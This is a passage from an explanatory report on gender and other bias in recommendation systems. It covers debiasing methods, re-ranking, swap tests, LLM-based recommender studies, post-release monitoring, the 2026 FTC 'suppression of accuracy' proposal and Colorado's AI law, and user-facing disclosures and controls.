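Their proof contains a useful limit on what any system can do with such vectors. If *A* is the accuracy of the best possible guesser, averaged over the two sexes, and Δ is the difference between the average scores that men and women get for an item, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

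Δ ≤ 2*A* − 1.

If nobody can do better than chance, *A* is 0.5 and the average scores must be equal. If the best guesser is right 60% of the time, the averages can differ by at most 0.2. An accuracy of 82%, as in the Spotify study, allows a difference of up to 0.64, so it guarantees very little. The limit depends on the best possible guesser, but engineers can test only the ones they build. A system may learn to defeat the guesser it was trained against while leaving a pattern that a stronger one could find. Engineers should therefore freeze the finished system and train several new guessers against it.

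Recent evidence suggests that a correction reduces accuracy only slightly at first, but much more as it gets stronger. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) studied fairness towards less popular films using ratings from MovieLens. A small weight on the adversary raised the fairness score by 101.5% and lowered the usefulness of the recommendations by 2.1%. With larger weights, fairness improved more slowly and accuracy fell much faster. These figures concern the exposure of films, so they don't predict how much accuracy a job site would lose. They are still a reason for a job site to try several weights and plot both fairness and accuracy, because a small weight may be enough.

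The loss can also be larger than the 2% average for some users. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that privacy protections may harm underrepresented users and people with niche tastes most, because the system already has less data about them. Training against an association could have the same effect. For example, hiding everything that correlates with sex might make a site worse at recognising women interested in a women's engineering network. Engineers should measure accuracy separately for men and women, and for people with unusual tastes within each group.

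### Re-ranking to a target

Re-ranking changes the order of a finished list to meet an additional goal. It is easier to build than fair training and works with almost any recommendation system, but it is a stronger intervention because someone has to specify the result. Apple's filter for controversial pairs also works on candidate recommendations, but it removes them one by one and has no target for the whole list. Meta's Variance Reduction System adjusts bids to meet a target.

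Ekstrand and Kluver found that book recommendation algorithms often reproduce a reader's leaning towards male or female authors, and they measured how changing the balance affects accuracy. They tried three methods. The first goes down the original list once and discards any book that would worsen the current imbalance between male and female authors. The second returns to the top of the list after each choice and takes the best remaining book that wouldn't worsen the imbalance. The third works like the second, but its target is the balance in the reader's own history instead of equal numbers.

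Going back to the top makes a large difference. Suppose the original list has three books by men, two by women and then another by a man, and the site wants four. The single pass takes the first book, discards the second and third, and takes the next three, which gives the books ranked first, fourth, fifth and sixth. The method that goes back to the top takes the first, fourth, second and fifth. Both lists have two books by men and two by women, but the single pass includes the sixth-ranked book instead of the second because it never returns to a book it has discarded.

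The table shows the loss of accuracy for four algorithms that learned from which books people had read or otherwise interacted with, using data from Amazon, BookCrossing and GoodReads.

| Method | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers, single pass | 4.4% to 15.4% |
| Equal numbers, returning to the top | 1.7% to 8.0% |
| Reader's own balance | From a gain of 0.1% to a loss of 4.2% |

The worst results came from an algorithm that was trained on GoodReads ratings and had performed badly before the change. It lost 44% of its accuracy with the single pass and 23% with the slower method. Its accuracy rose by 5% when the target was the reader's own balance. A large percentage loss may therefore be due more to a weak recommendation system than to the target, so a company should also look at the absolute figures.

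Matching recommendations to readers' own history loses little accuracy, mostly because it is a weaker requirement. Someone who has read almost nothing by women will still be recommended almost nothing by them. The method stops the system from exaggerating that pattern, which may be all a bookshop wants. It would be a poor choice for recommending technology groups if a woman had joined few of them because she had never been shown them.

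Equal numbers can also be the wrong target. A reader's preference for novels by women doesn't need correcting, and a woman with no interest in technology won't want the events site to reserve places for it in her suggestions. If the site replaced a suggestion that 4% of new women would accept with a technology group that 2.74% would join, it would lose about 13 joins for every 1,000 women. That loss may be acceptable for one place in a list of ten but not for half the list.

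A re-ranked list can meet its target without helping the people it was meant to help. A bookshop could satisfy a rule about equal numbers of men and women by recommending the same few famous women to everyone, which would do little for a new author. Ekstrand and Kluver's methods did not restrict books whose authors had no recorded gender, so poor records would also weaken the correction. The shop should count how many different authors benefit and how many recommendations have missing data. It should also track whether users skip the promoted items. If women ignore the added technology groups for months, the site is probably showing them to the wrong women, and it should use searches or a question at sign-up to decide who sees them.

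### Changing only the user's sex

A swap test checks whether an attribute affects the output. An engineer copies a user's profile, changes only the entry for sex, and compares the two lists of recommendations. Repeating this for several thousand users shows how often the lists differ and which items appear or disappear. If technology groups drop out when "man" becomes "woman", the system is using an association between sex and interest in technology.

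When a test changes a Meetup profile from a woman's to a man's, women-only groups should disappear from the recommendations. The engineer should list permitted changes like this before running the test, since almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards. Estola also recommended test data designed to reveal unintended bias. Profiles with realistic but uncommon combinations, such as women who repair motorcycles, would cover cases that a random sample might miss.

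The test cannot detect proxies, which is a serious limitation. A system that has no entry for sex will always pass, because the engineer has nothing to change. The events site in the yoga example would get a perfect result, although yoga membership served as a proxy for sex. The Spotify model without gender would also have passed a swap test, although its vectors revealed the gender of most users.

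An engineer could try to fix this by changing the proxies too, for example by replacing a woman's first name with a man's, but it isn't clear where to stop. If the engineer also changes her groups, purchases and searches, the profile describes someone with different interests, who ought to get different recommendations. It's reasonable to swap names, which have no bearing on whether someone would enjoy a Python group, but not searches for programming, which are relevant to that.

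To catch what the swap test misses, the site can check whether, among its real users, men and women who have searched for programming equally often also see technology groups equally often. This comparison depends on choosing the right facts to hold fixed, as with the Berkeley admissions, so it can't replace the swap test. If a system passes the swap test but fails this comparison, it is probably using a proxy. Direct use of the attribute, which the swap test detects, is much easier for the engineer to trace and remove.

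### Recommenders built on large language models

Some companies now give a user's history to a large language model and ask it for suggestions. This makes deletion even less reliable, because such models can infer personal traits from text, as the earlier test on Reddit comments showed. For example, someone who writes "my husband and I are looking for a group" gives the model a clue that isn't in any database column.

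Small clues about who a user is can change the recommendations. Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, asked three small open models to suggest jobs or news, using the histories of 300 people for each task. They kept each user's history the same and compared a request that referred to "this user" with requests that used "her", "him" or "them", or a description such as "a senior citizen".

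The researchers then tried the lightest possible correction, telling the model to be fair. They tested three instructions, which described the model as an unbiased system, asked it to reflect on possible biases, or named the attribute it should ignore. In the best case, the instruction to reflect on biases reduced the differences between age groups in job recommendations by 74%. But with another model, Gemma, all three instructions made the results for "her", "him" and "them" more unequal. The gap between the group whose job list was closest to the neutral list and the group whose list was furthest from it rose from 0.061 to between 0.167 and 0.180.

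Some models also overcorrected. When a request combined a fairness instruction with the word "her", the recommendations could consist mainly of news about women, whatever the user had read before, because the instruction had drawn attention to the attribute it was supposed to neutralise. Accuracy barely changed for two of the models, but the third, LLaMA, saw its accuracy score on news fall from 0.61 to about 0.46 under two of the three instructions. An instruction that works for one model may not work for another, so a company should rerun its tests whenever it changes models.

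The score measures how unequally the groups' lists differ from the neutral list. If every group's list is completely different from the neutral one, the score is close to zero and looks excellent. Rotar and colleagues found this problem with age and news. A reviewer should check how much the lists change as well as how unequal the changes are between groups.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, tested how six open models' recommendations of films, books and games changed with the user's stated sex or race. For sex, they changed only the sentence "The user is a woman" to "The user is a man". They scored the difference between the two lists from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), giving more weight to items near the top. When sex changed, the average difference for films ranged from 0.29 to 0.72 across the models. Changing race had larger effects, and one model's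 film lists scored 0.98, which means they had almost nothing in common.

These are large differences for people with the same viewing history. But language models can give different answers after trivial changes in wording, so an engineer who repeats the test should also swap something irrelevant, such as an account number. If that changes the list almost as much, the model is unstable rather than especially sensitive to sex. The models in both studies were also small by current standards, so the results may not apply to those that large companies use today.

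Lu and colleagues also tried to remove gender from inside two of the models. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished the two versions of the request, and suppressed it, much as Islam and colleagues had done with user vectors. In one model, this made the internal difference between the versions almost eight times smaller, but the difference between its lists of films rose from 0.36 to 0.76. The lists also differed more in the other cases they measured. A company that checked only the internal difference would have concluded that the suppression worked, even though it made the recommendations depend more on the user's stated sex.

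Removal inside the model can work better than this. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) combines a similar subtraction with a small trainable part that controls how strongly to suppress each attribute while keeping information useful for recommendations. On two real data sets, the method made users' attributes harder to infer, and its recommendations remained competitive in quality with those of other methods. The method depends heavily on users' histories, so it offers least for new users, for whom sex and similar attributes are most predictive.

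Many recommendation systems use a language model to turn text into vectors, called embeddings, and pass these to an ordinary ranking model. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) examines a further risk, that an attacker who steals the embeddings could infer sensitive attributes from them. The attacker converts similar public data into embeddings with the same language model, trains a classifier on those and applies it to the stolen ones. A company should therefore protect embeddings as it would protect the original text, even after it has deleted every name and label.

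Before trying any of these corrections, a company should check whether including a sensitive attribute in the request improves recommendations at all. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a simple comparison in which the same model receives the user's history with sensitive attributes in one request and without them in another.

### Checking again after release

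A correction that works at release can stop working later. Jin and colleagues warn that a feedback loop can make a small remaining bias grow. Engineers may also add new data that brings back a proxy, or replace a language model with one that responds differently to the same instruction.

For the events site, the most useful figures are how often men and women with similar searches see technology groups, and how often they join when shown one. If women's share of the showings falls while their rate of joining stays the same, the system has probably begun to restrict what they see for no good reason. If both fall, either women have become less interested or the site is showing the groups to the wrong women. Showing technology groups to a small random sample of users each month would help distinguish these two explanations.

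The sample has to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. If 2.74% of new women join, 1,000 showings should produce about 27 joins, but chance alone will often move that number anywhere between 17 and 38. A drop from 27 to 20 in one month is therefore almost no evidence of a change. With 20,000 showings, the expected number is 548, and a fall to 400 would be clear evidence of a change.

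This monitoring requires data on users' sex, so the site shouldn't delete that data from all its records. It can store the data separately, where auditors can read it but the recommendation system can't, and ask for consent where the law requires it. Someone should also have the authority to restore the previous version of the system when the figures cross a limit set in advance. Otherwise the auditors may find a problem and have to wait months for the next release to fix it.

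## Whether changing accurate output deceives users

A company that limits an association usually doesn't tell its users. Some critics think this is wrong in itself, because people who use a recommendation system expect its best prediction.

A newcomer to the film site can't check whether the films on her screen are the ones she is most likely to enjoy, so she has to trust that the site was designed to find them. If its engineers have kept it from using a fact that would have improved the list, she gets worse suggestions without knowing it and has no chance to object. The engineers may have had a good reason, but they have put their aim ahead of hers and let her believe otherwise, like a financial adviser who quietly avoids tobacco shares because he disapproves of smoking. Someone who rejects Schauer's defence of generalising could still accept this objection, since they might approve of the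 change but want the engineers to disclose it.

If the founder of the dating service Keeper is right that its software ignored members' stated skin-tone preferences, those members have a strong complaint of this kind. They told the service what they wanted and reasonably assumed it would use their answers. The newcomer's complaint is weaker because it isn't clear what the film site promised her.

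### "Truthful outputs" and the Colorado lawsuit

The Trump administration has turned the objection into a legal argument. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump warned that a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models "to produce false results" to avoid affecting protected groups differently. He told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain within 90 days when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to models' "truthful outputs". The order does not define a truthful output or give an example of a false one.

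In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring companies that use AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to avoid algorithmic discrimination and assess the risks in advance. The law had not yet taken effect when xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block it on April 9, 2026. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, arguing that the law compelled developers to discriminate and so violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Three days later, a federal court temporarily stopped Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

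That order is little evidence of who was right. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the court paused enforcement because Colorado was likely to replace the law, and didn't rule on the constitutional argument. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's pending challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

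The new law drops the advance assessments and the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Colorado's existing discrimination laws still apply, and developers and the companies that use their systems can each be liable for their share of a violation. Otherwise the law relies mostly on disclosure. A company must tell people when automated technology will influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the technology's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

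The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) doesn't cover most recommendation systems. Its definition of a consequential decision excludes "advertising, marketing, differentiated product recommendations, search, or content moderation". The law can cover software that ranks job applicants for an employer, but apparently not software that decides who sees the employer's advertisement, even though that can keep people from applying. Dating isn't among the areas the law covers either. A company therefore can't cite this law as its reason for changing film, dating or event suggestions.

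### The FTC's argument, step by step

The FTC (2026) published a proposed policy statement on July 1, about 16 weeks after Trump's deadline, following a 2–0 vote. It relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

*FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, by the law firm Steptoe, reports the FTC's premise that people generally use AI systems to get accurate predictions, recommendations or decisions. The FTC reasons that developers market their systems as producing the best output the technology allows, so consumers reasonably expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise. A developer who deliberately steers the output towards another objective without disclosing it is therefore probably deceiving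 them. The FTC gives the example of a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answer to a factual question to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices".

Under this theory, ordinary mistakes aren't deception, because the developer didn't intend them. But the developer's motive for steering makes no difference, so obeying a state law is no defence. The FTC argues that a state can't require a company to break federal law, so Colorado's law is "impliedly preempted", or overridden, wherever the two conflict. The FTC knew that Colorado had rewritten its law but thought the new version "poses many of the same concerns", because developers might alter a model's output to avoid liability.

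The FTC supports its claim that people rely on AI output with a finding, attributed to Anthropic, that consumers accept it without further checking over 90% of the time. PPC Land traces the figure to a Forbes column and describes it as a share of users, not a share of the time. Neither version measures what people expect from a ranked feed or a list of related products.

According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, the FTC also accepts that AI systems have legitimate goals besides accuracy, including brevity, clarity and relevance, and that users may ask for inaccurate output, such as fiction. The proposal doesn't draw a clear line between balancing such goals and steering.

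A company can avoid deceiving users by disclosing what it does. *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an FTC text published by Compliance Alliance, requires the company to make clear that it is prioritising objectives other than those consumers requested or would expect. A sentence in the terms of service won't be enough, and neither will a notice that appears once and is afterwards found only in the small print. The further the system departs from what people expect, the more prominent the notice has to be.

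The option of posting a notice weakens the FTC's case against Colorado. Courts find this kind of conflict between federal and state law when a company can't comply with both. If a notice makes a correction lawful under federal law, a company can comply with both by making the correction Colorado wants and posting the notice. Bilal Sayyed (2026), a former FTC official, makes this objection in his comment on the proposal, although he supports requiring companies to disclose objectives that consumers wouldn't expect. No court has yet ruled on the FTC's theory.

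### Whether it reaches recommendations

The FTC's premise mentions recommendations and isn't limited to chatbots. PPC Land suggests the theory could apply to any AI-powered tool, including software that bids for advertising space, that behaves differently from its marketing. But the marketing claims the FTC cites are for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, and its main example is a factual question. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) treats the proposal as aimed at chatbots' answers.

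Techdirt's reading fits the examples better. The proposal would most plausibly affect recommendations that users request from a chatbot. If a user asks which local group she is most likely to enjoy, and the developer has secretly trained the chatbot to name a different one, that closely resembles the FTC's example. It would be much harder to accuse an events site of deception if it never claimed to rank groups by how likely users were to enjoy them.

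The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August, after comments closed on July 31. The FTC may have adopted, changed or dropped it since then, so it's worth checking its status before relying on it. Even a final statement would only describe how the FTC intends to apply existing law, without creating new duties by itself.

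### The replies

Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), argue in joint comments that models have no natural, truthful output for a company to alter. The law firm ZwillGen similarly argues in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC has misunderstood how developers build these systems. Developers choose the training data and decide which answers to reward, so there is no earlier, neutral version to return to.

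This is a good reply to the claim that every correction suppresses the truth. But it doesn't excuse a company that trains its chatbot to give a false date or statistic, because we can check the answer against the facts without needing a neutral version of the model.

Consumer groups also dispute that corrections make systems less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, says the FTC wrongly treats any attempt to address bias as a loss of accuracy, despite more than a decade of research to the contrary. The evidence on career recommendations partly supports the group, since correcting for sex slightly raised accuracy for occupations but slightly lowered it for college majors. However, some corrections do make recommendations less effective. When the events site could suggest a technology group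 to only half its newcomers, ignoring their sex reduced joins by 28%. A company that makes such a change shouldn't tell users that their recommendations will be just as good.

*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (EPIC, 2026) argues that a company doesn't deceive people by obeying a state AI law, and is more likely to deceive them by breaking it. A job applicant may well assume that a hiring tool complies with discrimination law. If she does, an accurate but illegal ranking would go against what she expects. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other civil-rights groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, which came while the administration was also retreating from disparate-impact enforcement.

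Opposition came from the right as well. In a public comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) agree that state AI laws threaten free speech, but they worry about federal regulators deciding what makes a model accurate. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, also wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Its *In re Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) objects on free-speech grounds and says the policy conflicts with the administration's own aim of encouraging AI innovation. Free Press (2026), a progressive media group, doubts that the FTC can determine whether outputs are true, and points out that the agency's earlier AI cases concerned false claims about products. One of those cases was against DoNotPay, which had claimed that its chatbot could replace a human lawyer.

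The proposal has some support. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national-security think tank, wrote in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that people now rely on AI for financial, legal and medical help, which makes the integrity of these systems a matter of consumer protection. That is a good reason to worry about a chatbot that gives altered medical advice, but a much weaker reason to worry about a film site that recommends fewer romances.

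### Answers, scores and lists

Whether a change deceives anyone depends on what the output claims. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what share of mechanics are women, and it answers 30% when its developers know the true figure is far lower. That answer is false even if the developers had a good motive. If they dislike the statistic's effect, they can have the chatbot give the true figure and add context, such as why few women enter the trade.

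Risk scores are harder to judge because a probability can be correct for a group but uninformative about each person in it. With equal numbers of new men and women, an events site that ignores sex will give everyone a 4.48% chance of joining a technology group, instead of 6.22% for men and 2.74% for women. The single figure is correct for newcomers as a whole but less informative than separate ones. Adjusting scores to equalise the groups, however, can make them wrong. If the site raised the women's figure to 6.22% to match the men's, it would predict about 62 joins for every 1,000 women, but only about 27 would join.

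A vague score can still do harm. If Thomsen's hospital had equal numbers of patients from its two groups, with malignancy rates of 50% and 20%, software that ignored the difference and had no other information would give everyone a 35% chance of malignancy. That would be right on average, but a doctor might delay a biopsy that someone in the first group urgently needed. Suppliers of such scores should tell buyers which relevant facts the scores leave out. If the worry is how people use a score, it is usually better to keep the score accurate and change the decision rule, for example by having a person review borderline cases.

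A company that shows a list makes no such claim unless it does so in the heading. In the earlier example based on X's feed, a post with a 1% chance of a block scored 0.10 and ranked below one that scored 0.12. If the company changes the weight of a block from −10 to −5, the first post's score rises to 0.15 and it moves to the top, though the predictions stay the same. Neither order is the true one, because they differ only in how bad the company considers a block to be.

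The predictions behind a list can be accurate, but the order also depends on the company's aims. A site that demotes an insulting pairing or reserves a place for technology groups has changed its aims without making a false statement.

Headings can turn a list into a factual claim. "Most watched this week" is false if the site moves a less popular film to the top for variety. A dating app that shows a "94% match" shouldn't adjust that number to give users more equal exposure. "Frequently bought together" remains true if a shop deletes a dangerous item from the list, but not if it fills the gap with something customers rarely buy. When a company changes how it ranks a list, it should check whether the heading is still true.

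"Recommended for you" is less precise. It suggests that the site chose the items with the user's interests in mind, and perhaps that she will like them more than the alternatives. But in the earlier re-ranking example, giving one place in the list to a technology group reduced joins by only about 13 for every 1,000 women. Few people would use the site differently if they knew about that change, so it would be hard to show that failing to disclose it mattered to their decisions. It might matter if half the list consisted of such replacements.

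The demand for honesty also applies to companies that use controversial associations. Target hid its baby advertisements among lawnmowers so that pregnant women wouldn't realise it had singled them out. Facebook doesn't tell a woman that its predictions made her less likely than a man to see a mechanic's job. Many users also wouldn't expect a platform to rank posts for short-term clicks in order to earn advertising revenue. If silence about a correction is deceptive, so is silence about these practices, which often matter more to the user. The objection is a strong argument for disclosure, but it doesn't show that a company should keep an association.

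### Telling users what a list is for

The events site could put a short notice beside its suggestions: "We suggest groups based on your activity and location. We don't use the sex on your profile, except for groups restricted to women or men." Newcomers would know what to expect, and critics could test the claim. The broader claim "Your sex doesn't affect your suggestions" would be false if the system still used a proxy for sex, such as yoga membership.

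Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. Platforms can do this in their terms and conditions, but the FTC would consider that too obscure a place to disclose an aim users wouldn't expect. A company that operates in both the EU and the US should put the full explanation in its terms and a short version next to the recommendations.

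Explanations of individual recommendations need more care. An honest explanation such as "We're showing you this pram because you seem to be pregnant" reveals the user's secret to anyone looking at the screen. The site should describe its general method beside the list and give personal details only when a user asks for them in a private part of her account.

Disclosure also doesn't make every use of an association acceptable. A job board that announced "we show engineering vacancies mainly to men" would still be keeping vacancies from women, even though it was no longer deceiving them.

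### Controls that people can find, and that work

A site can also let users decide. For example, a woman who has had a miscarriage should be able to turn off baby products across the site, emails and advertisements without explaining why. The setting should last until she changes it. The company shouldn't use her choice to make other predictions, because hiding baby products can be a clue to something private.

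Many people seem never to find such settings. In 2019 the Pew Research Center asked American Facebook users to look at the page where the site lists the interests and traits it has assigned to them for advertising. Some 74% said they hadn't known the list existed, and about half were uncomfortable with it. Low use of a hidden control is therefore poor evidence that people don't care.

The controls may do little even for people who find them. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) used data from more than 22,000 YouTube users who had installed a Mozilla browser extension to measure how often YouTube kept recommending videos similar to ones they had rejected. The most effective button, "Don't recommend channel", prevented only 43% of the unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11%. Before telling users that they are in control, a company should run the same kind of test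 by having some of them reject a topic and counting how often it comes back.

The broadest control is a feed without profiling, which doesn't use a person's past behaviour or traits to predict what they want. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer one. Meta had such an option on Facebook and Instagram, but the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom complained that it was hard to find and that the apps kept returning people to the profiled feed. On October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach for Dutch users and to keep their choice when they closed the app or moved to another part of it. Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 a day for not complying, up to €5 million, and said it would appeal.

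There is little public evidence on how many people would choose such a feed and keep using it. In the closest large experiment, which Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, Meta switched a random group of consenting American users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram than people who kept the usual feed, and saw more content from untrustworthy sources. They hadn't chosen the feed, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do with a free choice, but the drop in use suggests that platforms have a commercial reason to make the option inconvenient.

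A feed without profiling won't necessarily treat groups more equally. If it shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first, it can still reflect the system's past recommendations of whom to follow. If it ranks items by overall popularity, it favours majority tastes, as in the dating example where a small difference in likes kept most dark-skinned members out of newcomers' suggestions. The events site could instead let people browse all nearby groups by date or distance, so that a woman could find the Python group whatever the system had predicted about her.
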